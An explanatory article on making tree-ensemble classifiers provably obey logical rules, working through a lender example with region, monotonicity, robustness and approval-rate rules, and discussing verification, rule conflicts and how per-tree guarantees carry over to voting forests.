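# Training tree ensembles to obey logical rules: what the guarantee covers and what it does not

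## Tree ensembles, rules, and two ways to get a guarantee

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts an input by a short series of yes-or-no tests. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known kinds. They do well on tabular data, where every case is a row with the same columns. The review *Decision trees* (2023) describes XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees, as widely considered the method of choice for such data.

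Ordinary training fits an ensemble to examples without accounting for rules that hold for reasons outside the data, such as a law against lending to minors. A lender can write such a rule as a specification, a logical formula about the model's inputs and outputs, and require the model to obey it on every possible input, including those no applicant has ever had. This requirement is realistic for tree ensembles because their outputs change only at a finite number of thresholds, so a rule about infinitely many inputs reduces to finitely many cases.

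### How one tree divides the inputs

Take an invented lender with 1,000 past applications, half of them approved. Each application has three features: age, yearly income and debt ratio (the share of income that goes to repaying debts). A learning program might produce this tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Tests on the way to it | Past applications | Approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income ≤ 30,000 | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
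| B | income > 30,000 and debt ratio ≤ 0.4 | 450 | 405 | 0.9 |
| C | income > 30,000 and debt ratio > 0.4 | 150 | 15 | 0.1 |

A leaf's score is the fraction of its training examples that the lender approved, and the tree approves a new applicant if the score is above 0.5. Each leaf is a box in the space of inputs. The output is constant inside the box and jumps at its edges. A box has no edges along an input that the tree does not test. Leaf B puts no limit on age, so it covers applicants aged 9 and 109.

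The cuts come from a search that scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the user guide to a Python machine-learning library, sets out in full. At each node the program tries every feature and every threshold that lies midway between two neighbouring values in the data. Each candidate cut divides the node's $n$ examples into a left group and a right group, and the program computes

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H(\text{left}) + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H(\text{right}),$$

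where $H$ measures how mixed the classes are. A common choice is the Gini impurity, $H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, with $p_k$ the share of class $k$ in the group. With two classes it runs from 0 for a pure group to 0.5 for an even mix. The program keeps the cut with the smallest $G$ and repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a stopping condition, such as a depth limit or a minimum number of examples. In the lender's data, the cut at an income of 30,000 lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.38, and the cut on debt ratio lowers that of the higher-income group from 0.42 to 0.18. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best cut available at each node and never goes back. Finding the best tree outright is NP-complete, so practical learners settle for this.

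Only the training examples enter into $G$. Now suppose the lender has two rules. The first is a region rule, which fixes or forbids a class for every input in a stated region:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{age}(x) < 18 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model declines } x.$$

The second is a monotonicity rule. For any two applicants $x$ and $x'$ with the same age and the same debt ratio,

$$\text{income}(x) \le \text{income}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{score}(x) \le \text{score}(x').$$

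The tree classifies 860 of the 1,000 past applications correctly but breaks both rules. A 17-year-old with an income of 45,000 and a debt ratio of 0.2 lands in leaf B and gets a loan. When an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 has their income rise from 28,000 to 32,000, they move from leaf A to leaf C and their score falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A specific input or pair of inputs that breaks a rule, as these do, is called a counterexample.

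### Forests and boosted ensembles

A single tree depends heavily on which examples happen to be in its training data. A random forest reduces this dependence by growing many trees that differ from one another. Each tree trains on its own sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, and at each node the learner considers only a random subset of the features. Some of the trees' errors cancel when the forest combines their predictions.

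A forest can combine its trees' predictions in two ways. In hard voting, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. In soft voting, the forest averages the trees' class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. The two methods can disagree: if three trees give an applicant approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, hard voting declines the loan by two votes to one, while soft voting approves it with an average of about 0.57. Scikit-learn's *Ensembles* notes that the library's forests average probabilities, whereas the original 2001 method had the trees vote. Anyone who wants to prove something about a forest has to know which method its software uses.

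Boosting grows the trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave. The leaves hold plain numbers, positive or negative, instead of class fractions. For an input $x$ the ensemble computes

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the number in the leaf of tree $t$ that $x$ reaches and $\beta_0$ is a constant, the base score. In a yes-or-no problem $f(x)$ is usually the log-odds of a yes, and the model approves when it is above zero. Forests and boosted ensembles are the same kind of model, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out, and differ in how the learner trains them.

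The base score is easy to overlook, but it can change the model's decision. Users give it as a probability, and XGBoost converts it to log-odds before adding it, so 0.5 becomes 0. Since version 2.0.0, the library estimates it from the training data unless the user sets it, according to XGBoost's *Intercept*. Suppose the estimate is 0.3, or about −0.85 in log-odds, and three trees contribute +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1. The trees alone add up to 0.8, which would be an approval, but the base score brings the total to about −0.05, so the model declines.

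An ensemble still divides the inputs into boxes. Two trees with three leaves each allow at most nine combinations of leaves, and the ensemble's output is constant on each combination that some input can reach. With a hundred trees, the number of combinations may be enormous, but it is still finite.

### Why good test accuracy does not establish a rule

People usually judge a classifier by counting its errors on examples kept out of training. If a rule covers every input, a finite sample of these examples can't prove that the classifier obeys it, although a single violation proves that it doesn't. The sample also often lacks the inputs that the rule is about.

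Suppose the youngest applicant in the lender's files is 19 and the next youngest is 20. Thresholds lie midway between observed values, so no tree can split on an age below 19.5. Every tree therefore puts a 17-year-old in the same leaf as a 19-year-old with the same income and debt ratio. The two get the same score, so the forest approves minors wherever it approves 19-year-olds. If the test examples come from the same files, they include no minors, and the measured accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model approves them.

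A few examples in the region do not solve this problem. Suppose the files contain four minors, all declined. If the learner requires at least five examples in a leaf, it cannot give these four their own leaf, so they share one with older applicants, whose outcomes may determine the leaf's prediction. (The scikit-learn documentation suggests trying five first, but notes that one is often best when there are few classes.) Even without a minimum, a cut that separates only four examples improves the fit only a little, and the greedy search may stop before reaching it.

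*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) documents the same failure on real data. The dataset covers 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and records whether the ground at each site slid sideways toward an open edge such as a riverbank. An XGBoost model with 100 trees and four features classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly. Kumar tested it against four rules that an engineer would expect such a model to satisfy and found a counterexample to each.

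One rule forbids a prediction of spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge when shaking is weaker than 0.35 g. Only four training observations lay in that region, and none showed spreading, yet the model gave a 54% probability of spreading at 2.501 km. It also violated a narrower version of the rule, limited to nearly flat ground, which covered a single observation, also negative. Another rule forbids the prediction where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The thresholds are engineering bounds for this site, not laws of physics, so one counterexample, at 5.001 m with a probability of 52%, could be dismissed as a disagreement about the exact threshold. A second, at 5.65 m with a probability of 91%, is harder to dismiss. The model also violated the fourth rule, a monotonicity rule, because stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk at one site.

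Explanations of single predictions would not have exposed the problem. Kumar applied SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to the 91% case. Distance, shaking and slope all pushed the prediction toward spreading, and groundwater depth, the feature the rule is about, contributed least. An engineer reading that breakdown would probably have found the prediction reasonable.

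Violations can also occur in regions too narrow for a test set to hit. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained an XGBoost model on a public breast-cancer dataset and searched it for "glitches", places where the output swings one way and back again as one feature rises slightly. They found a tiny range of one measure of cell deformity in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy drops sharply and then jumps back up, with all other features fixed. Three oncologists independently confirmed it as an anomaly. In the loan example, a model with a glitch might approve an applicant at incomes of 40,000 and 40,200 but decline the same applicant at 40,100, which a monotone model cannot do.

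### Guarantees and penalties

*Decision trees* gives the example of a bank that wants credit scores to be monotone in income. The bank can get this guarantee during training or afterwards.

A model is correct by construction if its training procedure can only output models that obey the specification. The bank's model then obeys the rule whatever the training data contained, but the bank doesn't learn where an unconstrained model would have violated it.

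Post-hoc verification checks whether a finished model obeys the specification, however the model was trained. The bank gets either a proof that it does or a counterexample. After a counterexample, the bank still has to repair the model.

Both are easy to do by hand on the three-leaf tree. Verifying the rule about minors means looking for a leaf that approves and also contains ages below 18. Leaf B is one, so the rule fails. To get the rule by construction, we can put an age test at the top of the tree and send everyone under 18 to a leaf that declines. Nothing the learner grows on the other side can then affect a minor. Both are harder with ensembles. There are too many combinations of leaves to list, so verification needs a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. For construction, a rule that each tree obeys must still hold after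 the trees' outputs are combined by voting or adding.

Either guarantee covers only the stated rule. Even a model that gives everyone a score of zero obeys both of the lender's rules. The guarantee also applies only to the specified inputs. Kumar proves or refutes each rule within fixed ranges of the four features and treats anything outside them as extrapolation.

A third approach looks similar and gives no guarantee. Learners commonly minimise a sum of two terms, a loss $L$ that measures errors on the training data and a penalty on something undesirable. XGBoost penalises complexity in this way, through the number of leaves and the size of the numbers in them. One can add a penalty for breaking a rule and minimise

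$$L + \mu V,$$

where $V$ measures the violations and $\mu$ sets their price. The learner will then accept a violation whenever it reduces $L$ by more than it adds to $\mu V$. Raising $\mu$ makes this rarer, but it cannot help with violations that $V$ fails to register. If $V$ counts violations on the training examples and the lender's files contain no minors, a model that approves every minor has $V = 0$ at any price. Where $V$ does cover the whole input space, a final value of zero would prove the rule, but then the check of the finished model supplies the proof and the penalty has only made a good result more likely.

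Researchers have placed both strict and soft constraints on single trees for decades. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees* (Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, 2022) describes a method that Quinlan and Rivest proposed in 1989 to keep trees small, and a 1991 method by Núñez that took into account background knowledge about the features, and the cost of obtaining each, when choosing cuts. In 1995 Ben-David built a soft penalty on non-monotonicity into the greedy search by adding a measure of conflict between the tree's branches to the usual information score for choosing cuts. Other researchers grew a tree first and then pruned it or relabelled its leaves until it was monotone.

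Bride, Hóu and colleagues (2019) used the phrase "correct-by-construction" for tree ensembles in *Silas*, which presented a classification tool of the same name. They defined it as the ability to train models "guaranteed correct w.r.t. user specifications", and in their comparison neither neural networks nor other tree ensembles had this ability. Silas has a module for each kind of guarantee. One builds a rule into every tree during training, and the other verifies a finished model. Chandra and colleagues (2025) still divided the field into methods that act during design and methods that verify afterwards. Their own tool belongs to the second group, and they left open how to design ensembles without glitches.

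## Writing the rule and finding out whether any model can obey it

A guarantee covers a rule exactly as written, so the lender first has to turn a requirement such as "no loans to minors" or "similar people get the same answer" into a formula. The form of the rule determines which methods can enforce it and whether any useful model can obey it. The lender can often check the latter before training anything.

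Rules differ in what it takes to break them. A single applicant can break a region rule, while breaking a monotonicity rule takes two. A rule about approval rates concerns a whole population, and no applicant or pair of applicants breaks it alone. (Nanfack and colleagues also count limits on a tree's size or depth as constraints. Those restrict the tree's shape and not its outputs, so they are not specifications.)

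### Rules about one applicant

In general form, a region rule forbids a class $c$ throughout a region $R$:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) \neq c.$$

With two classes, forbidding one forces the model to predict the other. In the rule for minors, $R$ is age below 18 and $c$ is approval. A region can involve several features, as in Bride and colleagues' example of a model that predicts whether a used car at auction is a good buy. If a manufacturer has recalled every car of one model and year, the rule forbids the prediction "good buy" wherever make, model and year match.

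### Rules about two applicants

The lender's monotonicity rule compares two applicants who differ only in income. A rule for the debt ratio has the opposite direction, since more debt should not raise the score. Someone who knows the subject has to choose these directions. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) chose them for three detectors: one for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, one for Twitter spam accounts and one for spam links. They based their choices on what makes an input more suspicious and what costs an attacker money. In 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, against $298 for longer names. Their rule therefore lets a longer name raise the suspicion score but never lower it.

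They also defined four other two-input rules. Their classifiers detect something bad, so a high score counts against the input. To match, let $F = -f$ be the lender's score for declining. The model declines when $F(x) \ge 0$, and $g(F(x))$ is its probability of declining, where $g$ turns log-odds into a probability. Chen and colleagues call a feature low-cost if a person can change it with little effort. Suppose the lender checks ages against passports but does not verify income or debt ratio, so those two are low-cost. Each rule below applies to every pair of applicants $x$ and $x'$.

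| Rule | If $x$ and $x'$ … | then | For the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | differ only in feature $j$ | $\lvert F(x)-F(x')\rvert \le c$ | Restating the debt ratio alone moves the score by at most $c$. |
| High confidence | differ only in low-cost features, and $g(F(x)) \ge \delta$ | $F(x') \ge 0$ | With $\delta = 0.98$, someone whom the model declines at 98% cannot get the loan by restating income and debt ratio. |
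| Redundancy | differ only in low-cost features, agree on at least one whole group of them, and $g(F(x)) \ge \delta$ | $F(x') \ge 0$ | With income and debt ratio as two groups, that person would have to misstate both. |
| Small neighbourhood | satisfy $\max_i \lvert x_i-x'_i\rvert/\sigma_i \le \varepsilon$ | $\lvert F(x)-F(x')\rvert \le c\,\varepsilon$ | If incomes have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, income may differ by up to 2,000, and the other features by similarly small amounts. |

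A probability of 98% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.89. If changes to low-cost features can never lower $F$ by more than 3.89, a score that starts at 3.89 or above cannot fall below zero, and the high-confidence rule holds. This condition, which Chen and colleagues call the maximum score decrease, is stronger than the rule because it also applies to applicants about whom the model is unsure.

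How strict these rules are depends on their constants. For the spam detectors, Chen and colleagues set the stability constant at 8, which still allows a change in one feature to move the score from −4 to +4, or the probability from about 2% to about 98%. For the mining detector they set it at 0.1 for all seven features, which looks far stricter. The following calculation is not from their paper. Changing the seven features one at a time can turn any website into any other, and each change moves the score by at most 0.1, so the scores of any two websites differ by at most 0.7. Because the detector outputs both classes, some scores are positive and others negative, so all of them lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and the probabilities lie between about 33% and 67%. No website reaches 98%, so the high-confidence rule never applies.

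The detector trained for stability still classified 99.8% of the test websites correctly, because the decision depends only on the sign of the score. Dividing every leaf value and the base score by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes every change in score 100 times smaller. A bound on the score therefore restricts decisions only if something else fixes the scale, such as a requirement that the score convert to a realistic probability.

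### All inputs, or the inputs near a test set

All these rules are global, meaning they cover every possible input. Much work on robustness measures something weaker. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if it assigns the same class to every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, and researchers commonly report the share of test points where this holds. A lender might find that 95% of its test applicants would get the same decision if their income changed by up to 500. That figure is informative as long as future applicants resemble the test set. Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of assumption often fails in security, because attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set.

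Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a classifier with one feature to show that robustness checks can pass around every training point even though the classifier is not robust everywhere. They trained it on five points, at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 for one class and at 0.7 and 1 for the other, and it learned a boundary at about 0.6946. A check around the training points passes for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.0054, the distance from the boundary to 0.7. At the boundary, an arbitrarily small step changes the class. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This goes too far for a claim about one input, since a proof that a particular applicant's decision survives small changes is valid and may be useful to that applicant, though no number of such proofs at sampled points can establish that the rule holds for everyone.

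Training a model on the local version of a rule does not ensure that it obeys the global version either. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on local versions of their rules and then searched for global violations. In the spam-link data, they found a violation in every network.

### Testing whether region rules clash

Bride and colleagues write a specification as two formulas about the input. Approval implies one of them, $s_A$, and rejection implies the other, $s_D$:

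$$\text{for all } x:\quad (\text{approve}(x) \Rightarrow s_A(x)) \;\land\; (\text{decline}(x) \Rightarrow s_D(x)).$$

They give no condition for when a model can satisfy such a pair, but one follows from looking at a single input.

| $s_A(x)$ | $s_D(x)$ | What the model may do at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | approve or decline |
| true | false | approve only |
| false | true | decline only |
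| false | false | neither |

If both formulas are false at some input, each possible answer breaks the specification, so no model obeys it. If at least one formula is true everywhere, the model that approves where $s_A$ holds and declines elsewhere obeys it. A specification is therefore satisfiable exactly when

$$\text{for all } x:\quad s_A(x) \lor s_D(x).$$

Suppose the lender keeps its rule about minors and also promises to approve everyone with an income above 100,000 and a debt ratio below 0.2. The rule about minors restricts approvals, so $s_A$ is age ≥ 18. The promise restricts rejections, so $s_D$ is not (income > 100,000 and debt ratio < 0.2). Both formulas are false for a 17-year-old with an income of 120,000 and a debt ratio of 0.1, so no model can obey both the rule and the promise, however it is trained. Limiting the promise to adults removes the conflict, because $s_A$ is false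 only for minors, and the new $s_D$ is true for all of them.

A solver can find such a clash by searching for an input where both formulas are false. This search involves no trees or training examples, so it is much smaller than verifying an ensemble.

If the rules pass the test, some model can obey them, but a tree ensemble might not be able to. Suppose a specification requires approval whenever income exceeds 100,000 times the debt ratio, and rejection otherwise. The border between approval and rejection is then a slanted line. Trees that compare one feature at a time with a threshold divide the inputs into boxes, and finitely many boxes cannot follow that line exactly. Silas's trees can follow it because Silas allows arithmetic in their conditions.

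The test also checks one input at a time, so it misses conflicts with rules that compare two inputs. Suppose the lender requires that two applicants who differ only in age get the same decision. For any adult applicant, the model must decline a 17-year-old with the same income and debt ratio, so the two rules together force it to decline everyone, unless the lender applies the same-decision rule only to adults. Monotonicity can also conflict with region rules. If one rule requires approval at an income of 50,000 and another requires rejection at 60,000, with age and debt ratio the same, the score would have to fall as income rises.

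### Why "similar applicants, same decision" is too strong

Constant models obey every two-input rule described so far. For one natural rule, they are the only models that do. The rule extends local robustness to all inputs:

$$\text{for all } x, x':\quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x').$$

Let the features be real numbers that range over a box, and let $\varepsilon$ be any positive number. Take two applicants $a$ and $b$. Choose a whole number $N$ of at least $\lVert b-a \rVert / \varepsilon$ and place evenly spaced points on the line between them:

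$$z_i = a + \frac{i}{N}(b-a), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

Neighbouring points are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so the rule requires the model to give them the same class. All the points from $z_0$ to $z_N$ therefore have the same class, and so do $a$ and $b$. Since $a$ and $b$ were arbitrary, the model is constant. With $\varepsilon$ equal to 1,000 in income, a hundred steps link an applicant who earns 20,000 to one who earns 120,000.

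The same conclusion holds on any connected domain, meaning one that cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty open sets. The inputs that share $a$'s class form an open set, because every input within $\varepsilon$ of one of them has the same class. The inputs of other classes form an open set for the same reason. The first set contains $a$, so the second must be empty.

Gaps between possible values can break the chain. If the lender records age in whole years and $\varepsilon$ is half a year, the rule does not link a 17-year-old to an 18-year-old. Izza and Marques-Silva note that the impossibility returns once $\varepsilon$ is at least the step between values.

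One way out is to limit the change in score instead of forbidding a change of class:

$$\lVert x-x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lvert F(x)-F(x')\rvert \le \Delta.$$

The score can now change by up to $\Delta$ at each step of the chain, so the model can treat distant applicants differently. Izza and Marques-Silva object that two close applicants may still get different classes, which happens whenever their scores fall on opposite sides of zero. The small-neighbourhood rule has this form, with $\Delta = c\,\varepsilon$. Its bound is fixed, as it must be for trees. A bound of $c$ times the actual distance between the two inputs would shrink to zero as the inputs approached a threshold from opposite sides. The score could then never jump at a threshold, so the tree ensemble would have to be constant.

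Another way out is to apply the rule only to confident predictions. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, describe two versions. In the asymmetric one, an applicant whose prediction has confidence above $\tau$ must get the same class as every neighbour. In the symmetric one, two neighbours must agree only if both predictions have confidence above $\tau$. If the model approves someone at 95% and declines a near neighbour at 60%, the asymmetric rule with $\tau = 0.8$ counts a violation and the symmetric rule does not. The symmetric rule makes sense if the lender sends uncertain cases to a human underwriter. In both versions, the chain from a confident approval to a confident rejection passes through applicants about whom the model is unsure, and there it breaks. (Shrinking all scores would satisfy either version without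 changing a decision, as it does for stability.)

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, apply the asymmetric version to fairness. The rule covers any two applicants who differ by at most a small tolerance in every attribute except a sensitive one such as race, which may differ in any way. If the model is confident about one of them, it must give both the same class. They observe that without the confidence threshold, the tolerance would make violations inevitable whenever a decision depended on a continuous attribute such as income.

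A model can also decline to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class for inputs that the model cannot certify, and requires only that two neighbouring inputs never get different ordinary classes. According to *Beyond Robustness* (2021), any classifier can meet this requirement if it answers only in a region where its predictions are proved stable and abstains everywhere else. The lender must then pass the abstentions to underwriters, and a model that always abstains would obey the rule but leave them every case.

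### Rules about approval rates

Demographic parity requires a model to approve different groups at nearly the same rate. In the form given in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), every two groups $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

$$\lvert P(\text{approve} \mid a) - P(\text{approve} \mid b) \rvert \le \varepsilon.$$

The lender might compare applicants under 40 with older ones and set $\varepsilon$ at 0.05. Equalized odds, a related rule, compares the groups separately among people who would repay and people who would default. It is harder to check because the lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

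The probabilities depend on the population, which the model's trees do not describe. The three-leaf tree, for example, approves only applicants in leaf B. If 45% of each age group falls in that leaf, the gap is zero. If a recession lowers the younger group's share to 30%, the gap becomes 15 points, although the tree has not changed. Requiring parity in every possible population doesn't help, because only a constant model can satisfy that rule. If a model approves some people and declines others, at least one member of one group gets a different answer from some member of the other group, and a population made up of copies of these two people has a gap of 100 points.

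If the lender had an exact formula for its population, it could add up the probabilities of the boxes the model approves and calculate the gap, but in practice it has only a sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) explains that sampling can never guarantee that such a rule holds, but can support the claim at any confidence level below 100%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the price. Suppose the lender draws $n$ people independently from the population, applies the finished model and approves a share $\hat p$ of them. If the true approval rate is $p$, then

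$$P(\lvert \hat p - p \rvert \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$. For 10,000 people this is 0.0136, a margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

A gap involves two rates, so its margin is wider. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) applies the inequality to each group and adds up the chances of error. If the 10,000 people split evenly, each rate has a margin of 2.1 points and the gap has a margin of 4.2. To establish that the gap is at most 5 points, the lender would have to measure a gap of at most 0.8 points. If the smaller group has 500 people, the margin on the gap grows to 8.1 points, and even a measured gap of zero would not establish the 5-point limit.

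These margins assume that the sample was not used in training. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and found larger gaps between the sexes on new data than on the training data, especially when training data were scarce. Some methods meant to improve fairness doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows that a gap measured on training data carries over to the population if the model depends only to a limited degree on its training sample and no group's share shrinks toward zero.

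The simplest remedy is to hold back some of the data. The method in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's gap. If the bound exceeds the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives two possible reasons for that result: the requirements may be impossible to meet together, or there may be too little data to show that a model meets them. The lender can't tell from the message alone which applies. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) puts the bound into the training objective instead. Its method covers weighted majority votes, and its guarantee also holds only with a chosen probability.

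### Which methods each rule allows

| Rule | What breaks it | How to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Region rule | one input | build it into every tree, or verify the finished model |
| Monotonicity | two inputs | restrict the trees as they grow, or verify |
| Stability, high confidence, redundancy, small neighbourhood | two inputs | train against a solver that finds violations, or verify |
| Equal approval rates | a population | test on people kept out of training, with a stated chance of error |

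Verifying a two-input rule takes more work than verifying a region rule because the solver has to handle two runs of the model at once. Chen and colleagues' solver does this by using two copies of every variable.

Chen and colleagues' training method accepts a rule if the outputs the rule allows form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two allowed outputs is also allowed. A rule that limits the difference between two scores qualifies, but a rule that two applicants must get the same class does not. For example, the score pairs (3, 1) and (−1, −3) each give both applicants the same class, but their average, (1, −1), gives them different classes. The high-confidence rule does not qualify either, and they train for the maximum score decrease instead. A lender using their method may therefore have to rewrite a rule about decisions as a stricter rule about scores.

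## Building a region rule into every tree

The lender's three-leaf tree approved minors because none of its cuts involved age. Silas addresses this by putting the rule's test at the top of every tree. The procedure, which Bride and colleagues call Enforcement Learning, takes the training data and a specification in the two-formula form, in which approval implies $s_A$ and rejection implies $s_D$.

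### Growing one tree

The procedure has two steps.

1. Drop every training example whose label breaks the specification: every approval where $s_A$ is false and every rejection where $s_D$ is false.
2. Grow an ordinary tree $t$ from the remaining examples and put two tests in front of it. If $s_A$ is false for an input, the input goes to a leaf that always declines. If $s_D$ is false, it goes to a leaf that always approves. All other inputs go on to $t$.

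For a forest, the learner repeats step 2 for each tree.

Take the lender's rule about minors together with its promise to approve every adult with an income above 100,000 and a debt ratio below 0.2. Say that 50 of the 400 low-income applications came from minors, that clerks approved ten of these by mistake, and that no past applicant met the conditions of the promise. Step 1 removes the ten approved minors and leaves 990 applications, among them the 40 minors whom the lender declined. If the search then picks the same two cuts as before, the finished tree has five leaves:

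| Leaf | Tests on the way to it | Training examples | Approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced decline | age < 18 | none needed | – | 0 |
| Forced approval | age ≥ 18, income > 100,000 and debt ratio < 0.2 | none needed | – | 1 |
| A | everyone else with income ≤ 30,000 | 390 | 70 | 0.18 |
| B | everyone else with income > 30,000 and debt ratio ≤ 0.4 | 450 | 405 | 0.9 |
| C | everyone else with income > 30,000 and debt ratio > 0.4 | 150 | 15 | 0.1 |

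The 17-year-old with an income of 45,000, who was approved at leaf B of the original tree, now reaches the leaf where the rule forces a decline. The threshold of 18 comes from the rule, so the method works even if the data contain no minors. The method does not enforce the monotonicity rule, which the tree still breaks between leaves A and C.

A node in Silas can hold a whole logical formula, so each forced leaf needs one test. In a tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold, enforcing the rule requires two nodes after the age test, one for income and one for debt ratio. Applicants who fail either test must continue to $t$, so the tree needs two copies of $t$.

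Such a tree obeys the specification because its answer for an input $x$ is allowed in each of three cases. If $s_A(x)$ is false and $s_D(x)$ is true, the tree declines, which is allowed. If $s_D(x)$ is false and $s_A(x)$ is true, it approves, which is also allowed. If both are true, either answer is allowed, so the output of $t$ does not matter. This argument does not depend on the filter in step 1. The tree would obey the specification even if $t$ had been trained on mislabelled examples or had random leaves.

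The remaining case is an input for which both formulas are false. Bride and colleagues write that trees built this way are valid by construction, but this holds only if the rules do not conflict. If the lender's promise had no age limit, a minor could meet its conditions. The tree would then decline that minor if the age test came first and approve them if it came second, breaking one of the rules either way. Neither step of the procedure detects such a conflict, so the lender should run the satisfiability check on its rules before training.

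### From the trees to the forest

Bride and colleagues prove that a forest with two classes that decides by voting cannot break a rule that all its trees obey. They outline the argument for two trees, and it works the same way for any number. Without those conditions, a forest could in principle break such a rule.

Fix an input $x$ and suppose that every tree obeys the specification.

- If all trees give $x$ the same class, the forest gives that class too. The trees obey the specification, so the class is allowed.
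- If the trees disagree, at least one approves $x$, and since that tree obeys the specification, $s_A(x)$ is true. At least one other tree declines $x$, so $s_D(x)$ is true as well. The forest may then answer either way.

The proof uses only one fact about how the forest combines its trees, which is that the forest gives the trees' answer when they all agree. Hard voting does this by definition. In soft voting, the average approval probability is above 0.5 if every tree's probability is, and at most 0.5 if every tree's probability is. The trees can also have different weights, as in Silas, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

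A forest can approve a minor whom every tree declines if the trees and the forest treat ties differently. For example, if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as declining for a tree but as approving in the forest's software, the forest approves a minor who scores 0.5 on every tree. This can't happen with Enforcement Learning, because its forced leaves have scores of 0 and 1.

The converse of the theorem is false, since a forest can obey a rule that some of its trees break. Bride and colleagues point out that the other trees may outvote those that break it. The forest can obey the rule even if every tree breaks it. Suppose each of three trees approves minors in only one income band: below 20,000, from 20,000 to 40,000, or above 40,000, with a different band for each tree. Every minor gets one vote for approval and two against, so under hard voting the forest declines all minors although each tree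 approves some.

A checker that examines trees one at a time, like Silas's Model Audit, would fail this forest even though it obeys the rule. But requiring each tree to obey a region rule during training doesn't exclude any pattern of decisions that a rule-abiding two-class forest can produce. Any such forest can be converted by putting the forced leaves on top of each tree, which adds a few tests per tree. Inside the forced region, the specification allows only one answer, so the old and new forests agree. Outside it, the trees behave as before.

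A fixed forest also doesn't need the rule in every tree. With 100 equally weighted trees, forced leaves in 51 of them would decide the outcome for minors under either kind of voting. But if every tree obeys the rule, the guarantee still holds when someone deletes trees to save memory or changes their weights. The forest with the three income bands no longer has the guarantee once only one tree remains.

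### Three classes

Let the lender add a third answer, referral to an underwriter. Referrals are expensive, so a new rule says that the model may not refer anyone with an income below 10,000. Two trees give such an applicant the following probabilities:

| | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Tree 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.255 |

Tree 1 approves and tree 2 declines, so both obey the rule. A forest that averages them refers the applicant, although neither tree did. Bride and colleagues state, without giving an example, that their theorem does not extend beyond two classes, and they leave verification for several classes to future work.

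The proof fails for three classes when the trees disagree. Each tree obeys the rule, so any class a tree predicts must be allowed. With two classes, disagreement therefore means that both are allowed, and the ensemble can't break the rule. With three, averaging the trees' outputs can produce a class that no tree predicted, which the rule may forbid.

In general, if each tree's output at $x$ lies in a convex set of allowed outputs, the output of a forest that averages its trees lies in that set too, because a convex set contains every weighted average of its members. If the set is not convex, some weighted average of allowed outputs is forbidden.

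With the probabilities written as $p$, and ignoring ties, the rule against referral allows

$$\{p : p_{\text{refer}} < p_{\text{approve}}\} \;\cup\; \{p : p_{\text{refer}} < p_{\text{decline}}\}.$$

Each of the two sets is convex, but their union is not. Tree 1's output lies only in the set on the left and tree 2's only in the set on the right, and their average lies in neither. A rule that requires a particular class avoids this problem because its set of allowed outputs is convex for any number of classes. If the model must decline, for example, the allowed outputs are those with $p_{\text{decline}}$ larger than every other probability. When there are only two classes, forbidding one means requiring the other, so averaging preserves those rules too.

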